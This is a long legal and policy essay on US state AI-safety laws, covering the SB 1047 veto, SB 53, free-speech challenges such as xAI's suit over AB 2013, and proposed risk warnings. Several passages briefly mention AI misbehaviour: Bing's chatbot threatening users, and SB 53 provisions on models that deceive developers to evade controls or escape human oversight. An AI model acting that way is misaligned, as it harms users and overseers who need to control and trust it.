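Monsanto could complain that California wanted it to repeat a claim it believed was false. A developer whose chief executive has publicly warned of extinction would have trouble making that complaint about a similar warning. But the Ninth Circuit held in the glyphosate case that a company's objection doesn't by itself make a message controversial, and by the same reasoning a company's agreement wouldn't make it uncontroversial. A judge would still have to consider the wider dispute, and another developer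 could call LeCun as a witness.

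## California's SB 1047: how expert disagreement helped defeat a safety bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to guard against catastrophes. Because it mainly regulated what companies did rather than what they said, they would have had a weaker free-speech case against it than Monsanto had against a warning label. They didn't need to make that case, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, after eminent AI scientists had argued about it in public that summer.

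Opponents cited the unsettled science as a reason to reject the bill. But much of the disagreement among scientists was about whether this bill would do more harm than good, and Newsom also gave other reasons for his veto.

### What the bill would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

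Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of doing so. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen updates to the list of covered models. If a violation killed someone or damaged property, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation.

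The ban on release regulated conduct, but applying it would still have required judging the risk. A developer would have had to decide whether its model was unreasonably dangerous, and a court might later have had to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The bill would also have compelled some speech by requiring a senior officer to sign a yearly statement to the attorney general assessing the harms the model might cause.

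### Scientists and companies on both sides

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, but Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed it. In *California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* (2024), she argued that no developer can predict every use of its model. She also argued that the shutdown requirement would frighten people who build on openly released models, including university researchers, and that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

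Bengio replied nine days later in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). He called the bill a "bare minimum" that mostly turned the companies' voluntary promises into law. He also noted, and the bill's text confirms, that the shutdown duty covered only models still under the developer's control, an exception meant for open-source developers. Li's concern about liability is harder to dismiss, since a developer that may be held liable for how others use its model has a reason not to share it.

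Both scientists had some connection to the dispute beyond their expertise. According to a note under Bengio's article, the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, helped arrange the article. Fortune (2024) reported that Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, but her own article identifies her only as a computer scientist.

The companies were divided too. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to support it after amendments, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that backed the bill. A company can accept that a danger exists and still oppose a rule about it. OpenAI opposed this bill even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

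### The argument from missing evidence

Unlike Li, Zoe Lofgren came close to arguing that an AI catastrophe was unproven. Lofgren was a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In an August 7, 2024 letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation.

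Her source was an academic paper on open models, a narrower subject than the bill's. "Little evidence of harm" could mean that nobody had died in an AI-enabled attack, which was true but would remain true until the first such death. It could also mean that there was little evidence models were becoming able to help an attacker, a separate question that researchers could test.

Lofgren had a better argument about the tests. She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that developers had no standardized evaluations to confirm that a model could cause a critical harm. The bill also referred companies to federal guidance that did not yet exist. The final text required them only to consider such guidance, but they would still have had to judge "unreasonable risk" without an agreed way to measure it.

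Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House then urged Newsom to veto the bill, writing that it offered "very little public safety benefit", as Government Technology reported. Wiener answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that the idea of waiting for perfect information about risk "simply does not hold water". Lofgren had not asked for perfect information, but she had not explained how much would be enough.

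### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for trivial tasks.

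Neither objection depends on doubting catastrophic risk. The first implies that the bill should have covered more models, and it is conjecture, since Newsom offered no evidence that small models would become so dangerous.

Near the end of his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He did not explain what such an analysis would contain or what it would have to show.

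Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He did not write that the danger was unproven or that experts disagreed about it, so his complaint about evidence was about how legislators had designed the rules. Still, he praised federal work to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", the same words Lofgren had used in her letter to Wiener, and contrasted SB 1047 with bills he had signed on "specific, known risks". Under that standard, it would be hard to justify a law against a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated, however serious.

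Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI experts had helped write it. That is a weak answer, because eminent scientists' support shows what they believe and is not itself evidence about the models.

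Nobody outside the governor's office can say how much the scientific dispute influenced his veto. He began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he might have vetoed the bill on economic grounds alone. But the dispute made the veto easier to defend, because he could present it as a request for better science. He appointed Li, the bill's best-known scientific critic, to help lead that work.

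### What the companies spent

Google reported spending more than $10.7 million on lobbying in California in the third quarter of 2024, the most by any organization in a single quarter in a decade, according to CalMatters (2024). But not all of that money was spent against SB 1047. Nearly $10 million went to two associations for public campaigns, and LAist reported that their advertisements attacked two bills that would have made technology companies help pay for journalism.

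Meta spent nearly $366,000 on all its California lobbying in the same quarter. These totals cover many bills, so they do not show how much any company spent on SB 1047. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, according to KQED.

Spending on AI policy grew after the veto. AI and cryptocurrency companies put more than $39 million into California politics in 2025, according to the North County Daily Star's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that lobbyists in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry, reports that technology executives and investors started a political committee called Leading the Future with at least $100 million.

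### Did the industry manufacture the doubt?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the most detailed case that expert disagreement helped defeat SB 1047. It examines a 2024 article by seventeen academics who wanted a "high evidentiary standard" for risks before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Five of them had industry ties that the article did not disclose. They included Li, as well as a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI companies. In October 2024 the academics added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations.

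That was a serious failure of disclosure, but it falls well short of what the tobacco companies did. Nothing has emerged to suggest that the scientists who opposed SB 1047 or asked for more evidence privately believed the opposite. Arvind Narayanan, another of the seventeen, had already published his doubts about estimates of AI risk in a book with Sayash Kapoor. Casper and colleagues themselves describe the people calling for evidence-based policy as a diverse group who often disagree with one another.

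The industry argued against SB 1047 by citing doubts that independent people already held. In its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the trade association NetChoice correctly told the governor that academics from leading universities opposed the bill. Carnegie Endowment (2024) also described criticism from civil society and the public sector.

However, money can influence a debate without anyone lying. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) summarizes researchers' arguments that AI companies shape the evidence by controlling data and computing power, and by paying for academic work and conferences. Such influence would be hard to detect, because a company can fund researchers who already hold views that suit it. But if this influence counted as manufacturing doubt, the charge would apply to much of academic computer science, including some of the people who want stricter rules.

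### How much evidence a legislature should wait for

Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of proof would favor the industry even if everyone who asked for it were sincere, because companies decide what to reveal about their own systems. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Past success can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before its crew died on the tenth.

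One paper sets three unattributed passages side by side: a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and House Democrats' complaints about SB 1047. All three call for waiting until the evidence is better, and a reader would struggle to tell them apart. The comparison shows that the argument is convenient for people who want delay, but not that it is wrong about AI, since someone with good reason to wait would use the same words.

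Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list fifteen goals for process regulation, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

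SB 1047 banned the release of dangerous models and also required published safety protocols and incident reports. On this reasoning, the state of the evidence could have justified postponing the ban, but not the other two requirements.

Opponents replied that even modest rules have drawbacks. Li thought the bill would make developers defensive, and Lofgren feared that companies would stop sharing their models. Both thought it addressed the wrong harms. The venture capitalist Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, wanted lawmakers to wait until they understood the "marginal risk", meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. SB 1047 partly met that objection by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

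Lawyers can also use a company's written records against it in court. Casper and colleagues see this as a benefit because it pushes companies to be careful. They answer the objection that reports could lead to stricter laws by arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers.

I find their case convincing as an argument about politics, but it runs into the law on compelled speech.

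Nine of the fifteen goals would require companies to document something, and companies that have to write about their own risks can raise the objection that defeated California's climate risk reports in 2026.

Legislators still have to choose between acting too early and waiting too long, which the International AI Safety Report has called the "evidence dilemma" since its first edition in January 2025. Adopting a reporting duty too early seems a smaller mistake than adopting it too late, because a legislature can repeal it. A ban that drove developers to stop releasing open models might be harder to undo.

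### The expert report of June 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on the most capable models. The group's final report, published on June 17, 2025, endorsed no particular bill but recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation.

*SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a conclusion, drawn from the history of tobacco, that governments need to see companies' internal risk assessments and research findings. AI developers know more than anyone else about their own models, so outsiders can't make good policy without that information.

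The comparison with tobacco companies works well for test results, which an AI developer could hide as those companies hid their research. It works less well for the chance of a catastrophe in ten years. Developers may be no better able to estimate that chance than anyone else, and publishing their files would not change that.

The working group also reported that evidence of AI risk had grown between its draft in March 2025 and its final version in June, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*. The group found more evidence that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more evidence for concerns about loss of control. This finding is more credible because Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders. It also suggests that the demand for evidence was not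 simply a way to stall, since the group looked for evidence and reported what it found.

### What survived in SB 53

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the working group's recommendations, but legislators weakened it during 2025. The July version comes from an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 in September 2025 |
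|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Explain any decision to release | Publish summaries of risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | Disclose whether it can | No duty |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow | Write, publish and follow | Write, publish and follow |
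| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Same as July |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |

The new bill left out the ban on release and the Board of Frontier Models from the start. It relied on published plans, reports and whistleblower protections, which are close to what Casper and colleagues call process regulation. It also created no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

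The cuts between July and September had little to do with scientific doubt. The committee said legislators made them to address opponents' concerns, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. Legislators removed the audits even though the working group had emphasized independent evaluation. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and let companies give the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for internally used models instead of publishing them.

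Anthropic supported SB 53, praising it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted changes, but they no longer argued from a lack of evidence. They complained instead that the bill ignored "very real risks" from small developers.

But the trade groups raised expert disagreement again when they objected to the whistleblower rules, which protect employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. They called that standard subjective because researchers may disagree about which experiments are risky. Legislators kept the wording, and Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

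## Frontier AI disclosure laws under free-speech law

SB 53 mostly requires AI developers to publish documents, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden them to release dangerous models. SB 53 is therefore milder but easier to attack on free-speech grounds. A company that must describe its own risks can argue that the state is compelling its speech, and the Ninth Circuit has accepted that argument against California's required reports on content moderation, harm to children and climate risk.

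The first appeal to test the argument on an AI law concerns AB 2013, a California statute on training data. The appeal's outcome will affect SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois.

### What SB 53 makes a developer say

*SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer has to publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large ones have to publish a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments.

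None of these duties requires a developer to say that AI is dangerous. The legislators addressed the danger themselves in the law's opening findings, where they wrote only that "there is concern" about catastrophic risks. A developer that considers the concern absurd can say so in every document it publishes, so it can't object, as Monsanto did, that it must repeat a claim it believes is false. It would have to object instead that the state makes it form or reveal opinions, and that objection is stronger against some duties than others.

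| Duty | What the developer supplies | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a new model | Facts | Scope 1 and 2 emissions reports (allowed, 2026) |
| Safety framework | A plan, with some judgments | Social media moderation reports (blocked, 2024) |
| Published summaries of risk assessments | Judgments, with some test results | Climate risk reports (blocked, 2026) |
| Confidential summaries for the state | Judgments | Assessments of harm to children (blocked, 2024) |
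| Incident reports | Mostly facts | Scope 1 and 2 emissions reports (allowed, 2026) |
| Ban on false statements | Nothing, since it only restricts speech | Tobacco racketeering judgment (upheld, 2009) |

### The safety framework

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its use of outside assessors, and how it protects a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) from theft. The framework must also cover the danger that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

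Most of the required disclosure describes the company's own procedures. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the judges who blocked California's moderation reports in 2024 suggested that a state could require companies to publish their "existing content moderating policies". The main AI developers already had safety frameworks before SB 53. But California lost the moderation case partly over categories the state had chosen, such as hate speech.

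SB 53 defines its own category, catastrophic risk, which covers only harm that occurs when a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A developer that agrees with Yann LeCun may regard a model evading control as fantasy, but it must still describe how it would identify a model capable of doing so.

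The state can reasonably answer that a company can set a threshold without predicting that any model will cross it, just as a building manager can explain what sets off the fire alarm without expecting a fire. People also argue much less about what counts as 50 deaths than about what counts as hate speech.

A large developer must also follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This requirement regulates conduct, although the developer writes the framework itself.

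Critics can fairly object that such a law lets a company say it does almost nothing. SB 53 lists subjects for developers to address but sets no minimum for any of them. A developer could write, for example, that it uses no outside assessment. Breaking an ambitious promise can lead to a fine, while making a modest one carries no penalty, so a cautious lawyer would recommend modest promises. Publication puts some pressure on companies, because customers and journalists can compare frameworks and a developer that weakens its own has to explain why. But that pressure depends on people reading the documents.

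However, the lack of minimum standards helps the state in court, because the more a legislature dictates what a company's safety document must contain, the more the document looks like the government's message.

### Summaries of risk assessments

When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can include the summary in a system card, the technical report that developers usually publish with a model.

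A company can report as fact whether an outside laboratory tested its model and what the model scored, but whether that score means the model poses a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties is a judgment. That judgment depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and whether the safeguards would stop them, and specialists disagree about both. An opponent could use that disagreement to argue that the company's conclusion is an opinion, like the opinions that led the Ninth Circuit to block the climate risk reports and the assessments of harm to children.

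SB 53's summaries are easier to defend for two reasons. A developer has to summarize only the assessments it conducts under its own framework, so it reveals conclusions it has already reached. It also doesn't have to estimate a probability, and can instead report that a model failed to complete a test attack on a simulated power company and that this result falls below its threshold.

The summaries may have more trouble qualifying as commercial speech, and they would face strict scrutiny if they don't qualify. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to connect disclosures to a product and to information that helps people evaluate it. But an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the model. A programmer choosing a coding assistant learns little about its usefulness from an assessment of whether strangers could use it to make a virus. The law's findings mention protecting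 consumers but focus more on informing policymakers and the public. The state would do better to emphasize customers such as hospitals and banks, which give AI agents access to their networks and have good reason to ask whether a model might evade control.

### Reports that go to the state

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The state must keep these summaries confidential, so one objection to the cancer warnings, that they could mislead customers, does not apply. But the assessments of harm to children were confidential too, and the Ninth Circuit still held that the First Amendment applied.

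Reports of critical safety incidents are more factual. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. Each report gives the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

SB 53's duty to report deception by a model requires more interpretation. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Two engineers looking at the same logs could disagree about whether the model deceived anyone or malfunctioned. A company might use that disagreement to justify not reporting, and a court might use it to treat this part of the reporting duty as a requirement to state an opinion. If the court then struck down this part, the rest of SB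 53 could survive, because the legislature made its provisions severable.

From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents without naming companies. The public will learn about the incidents from the state, so developers do not have to publish accounts of their own failures.

### The ban on false statements

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban could apply to a blog post or an interview, because it isn't limited to the documents the law requires. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

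The tobacco racketeering case is the closest precedent, because cigarette companies lost it for publicly denying dangers they recognized in private. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, so courts would likely uphold the ban for statements a developer makes to sell a model. A chief executive's speech about the future of AI may not be commercial, though, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the government can't punish a false statement merely because it is false.

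The ban could also discourage companies from talking frankly about danger. Suppose a chief executive tells an interviewer that the company's models might help terrorists, while its system card rates the risk as low. A prosecutor could call one of the statements misleading, and the company's lawyers may decide it is safest to give fewer interviews. Companies that have warned about their technology would then face more legal risk than companies that have kept quiet.

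The good-faith exception should limit this effect, especially when experts disagree. If respected scientists put the danger anywhere from negligible to enormous, almost any sincere estimate is reasonable. The ban should therefore mainly affect false statements of fact, such as a claim to have run a test that nobody ran. Only the attorney general can sue, so developers don't face the private lawsuits that made Proposition 65 warnings nearly compulsory. Even so, a company that wants no legal risk will prefer vague language.

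### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and imposes similar duties. The state has already opened a register of large frontier developers. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will have less time to find out what happened, so early reports will contain more guesses, but the shorter deadline doesn't make a report more of an opinion.

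Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53.

An audit requirement avoids part of the free-speech problem because the auditor, not the developer, makes the judgment. The developer has to hire an auditor and open its files, as companies do for financial audits, and this is mostly conduct rather than speech. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework also answers a narrower question than whether AI is dangerous. However, a state that makes the company publish the auditor's conclusions compels it to distribute someone else's opinion, so it would be safer to send the audit to the state or have the auditor publish it.

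### The first test: xAI and training data

Under AB 2013, anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since 2022.

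xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued three days earlier, on December 29, 2025. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its complaint that the law hands competitors "a roadmap" to how it develops its models. It made three arguments: that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels its speech, and is too vague. The day after suing, it posted a short summary that it said gave away no secrets.

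Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in Southern California, refused to suspend California's AI training data law on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he rejected the trade-secret claim for now because xAI argued in general terms and never showed that its own datasets were unusual. He did find that xAI could sue, because it had complied only partly and the state would not promise not to enforce the law against it, which created a credible threat of enforcement. A developer that published a minimal framework under SB 53 could probably establish its right to sue the same way.

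Judge Bernal began with strict scrutiny because the law makes companies speak directly to the public. He then decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between AI models. xAI argued that the state's real aim was to expose biased data and so influence what xAI's models say. The judge replied that the language about bias came from a labor group that supported the bill and does not appear in the statute. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) includes his example of a consumer who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data before relying on it for medical purposes.

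He next had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, which would satisfy the lenient Zauderer test. But he applied the stricter Central Hudson test, noting that the Supreme Court had seldom used Zauderer outside cases about misleading advertisements. His choice is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's 2019 decision to apply Zauderer to Berkeley's phone notice, which did not correct a misleading advertisement.

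Under Central Hudson, Judge Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He was less sure that the law required no more disclosure than necessary, and left that question until there was more evidence. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success. So the ruling kept the law in force without deciding whether it is constitutional.

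Nobody in the case claims that scientists disagree about what a training set contains. If Judge Bernal hesitated to apply the lenient test to a list of datasets, another judge following his reasoning would be very unlikely to apply it to an assessment of catastrophic risk.

### The appeal

xAI appealed. In its July 2026 brief, California called the summaries "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, compares them to an ingredient label. A developer has to describe the kinds of data it used but doesn't have to hand over the datasets or its source code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should relax their review of laws that bring the public accurate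 information about commercial products.

The ingredient label is a good comparison for AB 2013 but a poor one for much of SB 53, because a summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment comes close to telling customers whether the product is harmful, which a list of ingredients doesn't do. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that, on one reading of recent rulings, judges are warier of laws that make a company imply its product is harmful than of laws that make it explain how the product works. California could therefore win completely on AB 2013 and still have to defend SB 53's risk summaries almost from the beginning.

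A broad loss would do much more damage. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a ruling for strict scrutiny would endanger SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, along with disclosure laws outside AI. Ben Rashkovich, who worked on the brief with the ingredient comparison, expects California to win, but he worries that companies could keep suing to suspend laws while models improve quickly.

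Three judges heard the appeal over AB 2013, California's training data disclosure law, on November 18, 2026. Nine days earlier, the Ninth Circuit had allowed a requirement to report emissions and blocked one to report climate risks. That ruling helps California on AB 2013, because a company's training data, like its own emissions, is a fact about its operations. At the argument, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). AB 2013 stays in force in the meantime, and Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

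California could have told Judge Forrest that the state can compel disclosure only of facts. That answer would have protected AB 2013 but somewhat weakened the defense of SB 53, so a state lawyer defending both laws has a reason to draw the line elsewhere, perhaps at information that matters to customers.

Neither this lawsuit nor the federal one described below challenges SB 53 or RAISE. xAI published a frontier AI framework, the kind of document SB 53 requires, on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. But its objections to AB 2013 could also be used against SB 53 and RAISE. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, treated the complaint as a preview of arguments that reach beyond training data. The trade-secret objection is weaker against SB 53 than against AB 2013, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets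 as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

### Drug prices at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court may decide the question before the Ninth Circuit resolves it for AI. In June 2026, the justices asked for the federal government's views on *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, a case about an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report to a state agency on the prices of some drugs, including why they rose. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Oregon in 2025, when the case was called *Stolfi* after an earlier state official.

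The Ninth Circuit gave states more room in one respect by holding that compelled speech can be commercial even if it doesn't propose a sale, as long as it tells people about the terms of an actual or potential transaction. Judge Bernal relied on this holding when he classified AB 2013's summaries as commercial speech.

He also took from the Oregon case a distinction between disclosures to the public, for which courts start with strict scrutiny, and reports to the government. If that distinction holds, SB 53's confidential summaries and incident reports might face an easier test than its published documents. But it is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision on assessments of harm to children, because those assessments also went only to the state.

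xAI (2026) filed a brief in the Oregon case on March 26, three weeks after losing before Judge Bernal. It argues that laws compelling speech typically trigger strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit's approach has "No Limiting Principle." This is the same worry as Judge Forrest's. Almost any fact about a company might interest some customer, so a test based on customers' interest could let a state demand nearly anything. The climate ruling offers one limit, because it separates facts about a company's own operations from its predictions and value judgments.

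If the justices accepted xAI's view, every document that SB 53 requires a developer to publish could face strict scrutiny. California would have little trouble showing a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would have difficulty showing that it could not pursue that interest without compelling speech. When the Ninth Circuit blocked the climate risk reports, it pointed out that the state could regulate emissions directly. By the same reasoning, a judge could say that California should have regulated dangerous models directly, as SB 1047 would have done.

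The federal government has reason to answer the justices carefully. It opposes many state AI laws, but its own agencies compel a great deal of speech, from drug labels to public companies' financial reports.

### The federal effort against state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might violate the First Amendment by making developers disclose or report information. It did not name SB 53. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the order singled out only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and that Commerce's list was due March 11, 2026. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, promised to push back against "the most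 onerous and excessive state regulation", according to CBS News.

An executive order can't cancel a state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the task force changes nothing for companies until the government sues and a court agrees. The Supreme Court's Roundup ruling rested on a federal statute, and Congress has passed no comparable law for AI models.

The order also told the FCC to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC defeated Berkeley's phone notice, but it is doubtful that its powers extend to AI developers.

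xAI sued over Colorado's law in federal court on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit about two weeks later. xAI made the free-speech argument. The government's complaint concerns equal treatment and argues that the law makes companies discriminate by race and sex, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

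PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* describes two disclosure duties in the Colorado law that resemble SB 53's. A developer has to publish a summary of how it manages foreseeable risks of discrimination, and tell the attorney general within 90 days if its system has caused or probably caused discrimination. xAI objected that these duties force it to adopt the state's idea of unfair discrimination. The objection is weaker against SB 53, because people disagree about when an unequal result is unfair but not about whether deaths are harmful. A developer reporting a fatal incident doesn't have to adopt a contested moral view, though it might still dispute whether its model caused the deaths.

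Congress could displace state AI laws but has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The administration published a legislative framework for AI in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg, but the framework does not itself displace any state law. California's SB 53 lets a developer follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's if the state finds them at least as strict, and the act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

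A bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would direct the FTC to write disclosure rules for the data used to train large models, Sokhansanj and Arnold report. Such a law would save developers from following a different rule in each state, but the First Amendment limits Congress as much as it limits California. If xAI persuades the courts that requiring it to describe its training data compels speech and deserves strict scrutiny, it could challenge the federal law on the same grounds.

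## A compulsory catastrophic-risk warning for AI models: four wordings tested

SB 53 makes developers publish documents that few of their customers will read. A state that wanted ordinary users to hear about catastrophic risk could make developers show them a warning, like those on cigarette packs. None of the main frontier AI bills, from SB 1047 to New York's RAISE Act, would do that. State legislators introduce more than a thousand AI bills a year, so a little-known bill may have proposed this, but no court has ruled on such a requirement.

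The AI warnings already in force mostly concern companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. It also requires them to remind minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. New York has a similar rule about telling users that they are not talking to a person.

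Nobody disputes that a chatbot isn't human, so these notices are about as factual and uncontroversial as compelled speech can be. SB 243 also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which is easier to challenge because suitability is a judgment. None of these notices mentions a catastrophe, and the closest ongoing court cases concern social media and food.

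### Warnings on social media

Minnesota was the first state to require mental health warnings on social media, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). Its health department wrote pop-up messages for users to see whenever they open a platform. One message, quoted by MPR News (2026), reads, "Extended use may affect sleep, school, work, and mood."

California's AB 56, also signed in October 2025, applies to minors who spend hours online. Its label cites the Surgeon General's warning that social media is associated with significant mental health harms and that nobody has proved it safe for young users. New York's version concerns addictive features (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*).

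NetChoice, the trade association that defeated California's assessments of harm to children, has sued all three states. In Minnesota it argued that the mental health effects of social media are the subject of "intense scholarly and social debate" (MediaPost, *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law*, 2026). The Minnesota law was due to take effect on July 1, 2026, but was on hold that day (Hoggard, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*, 2026).

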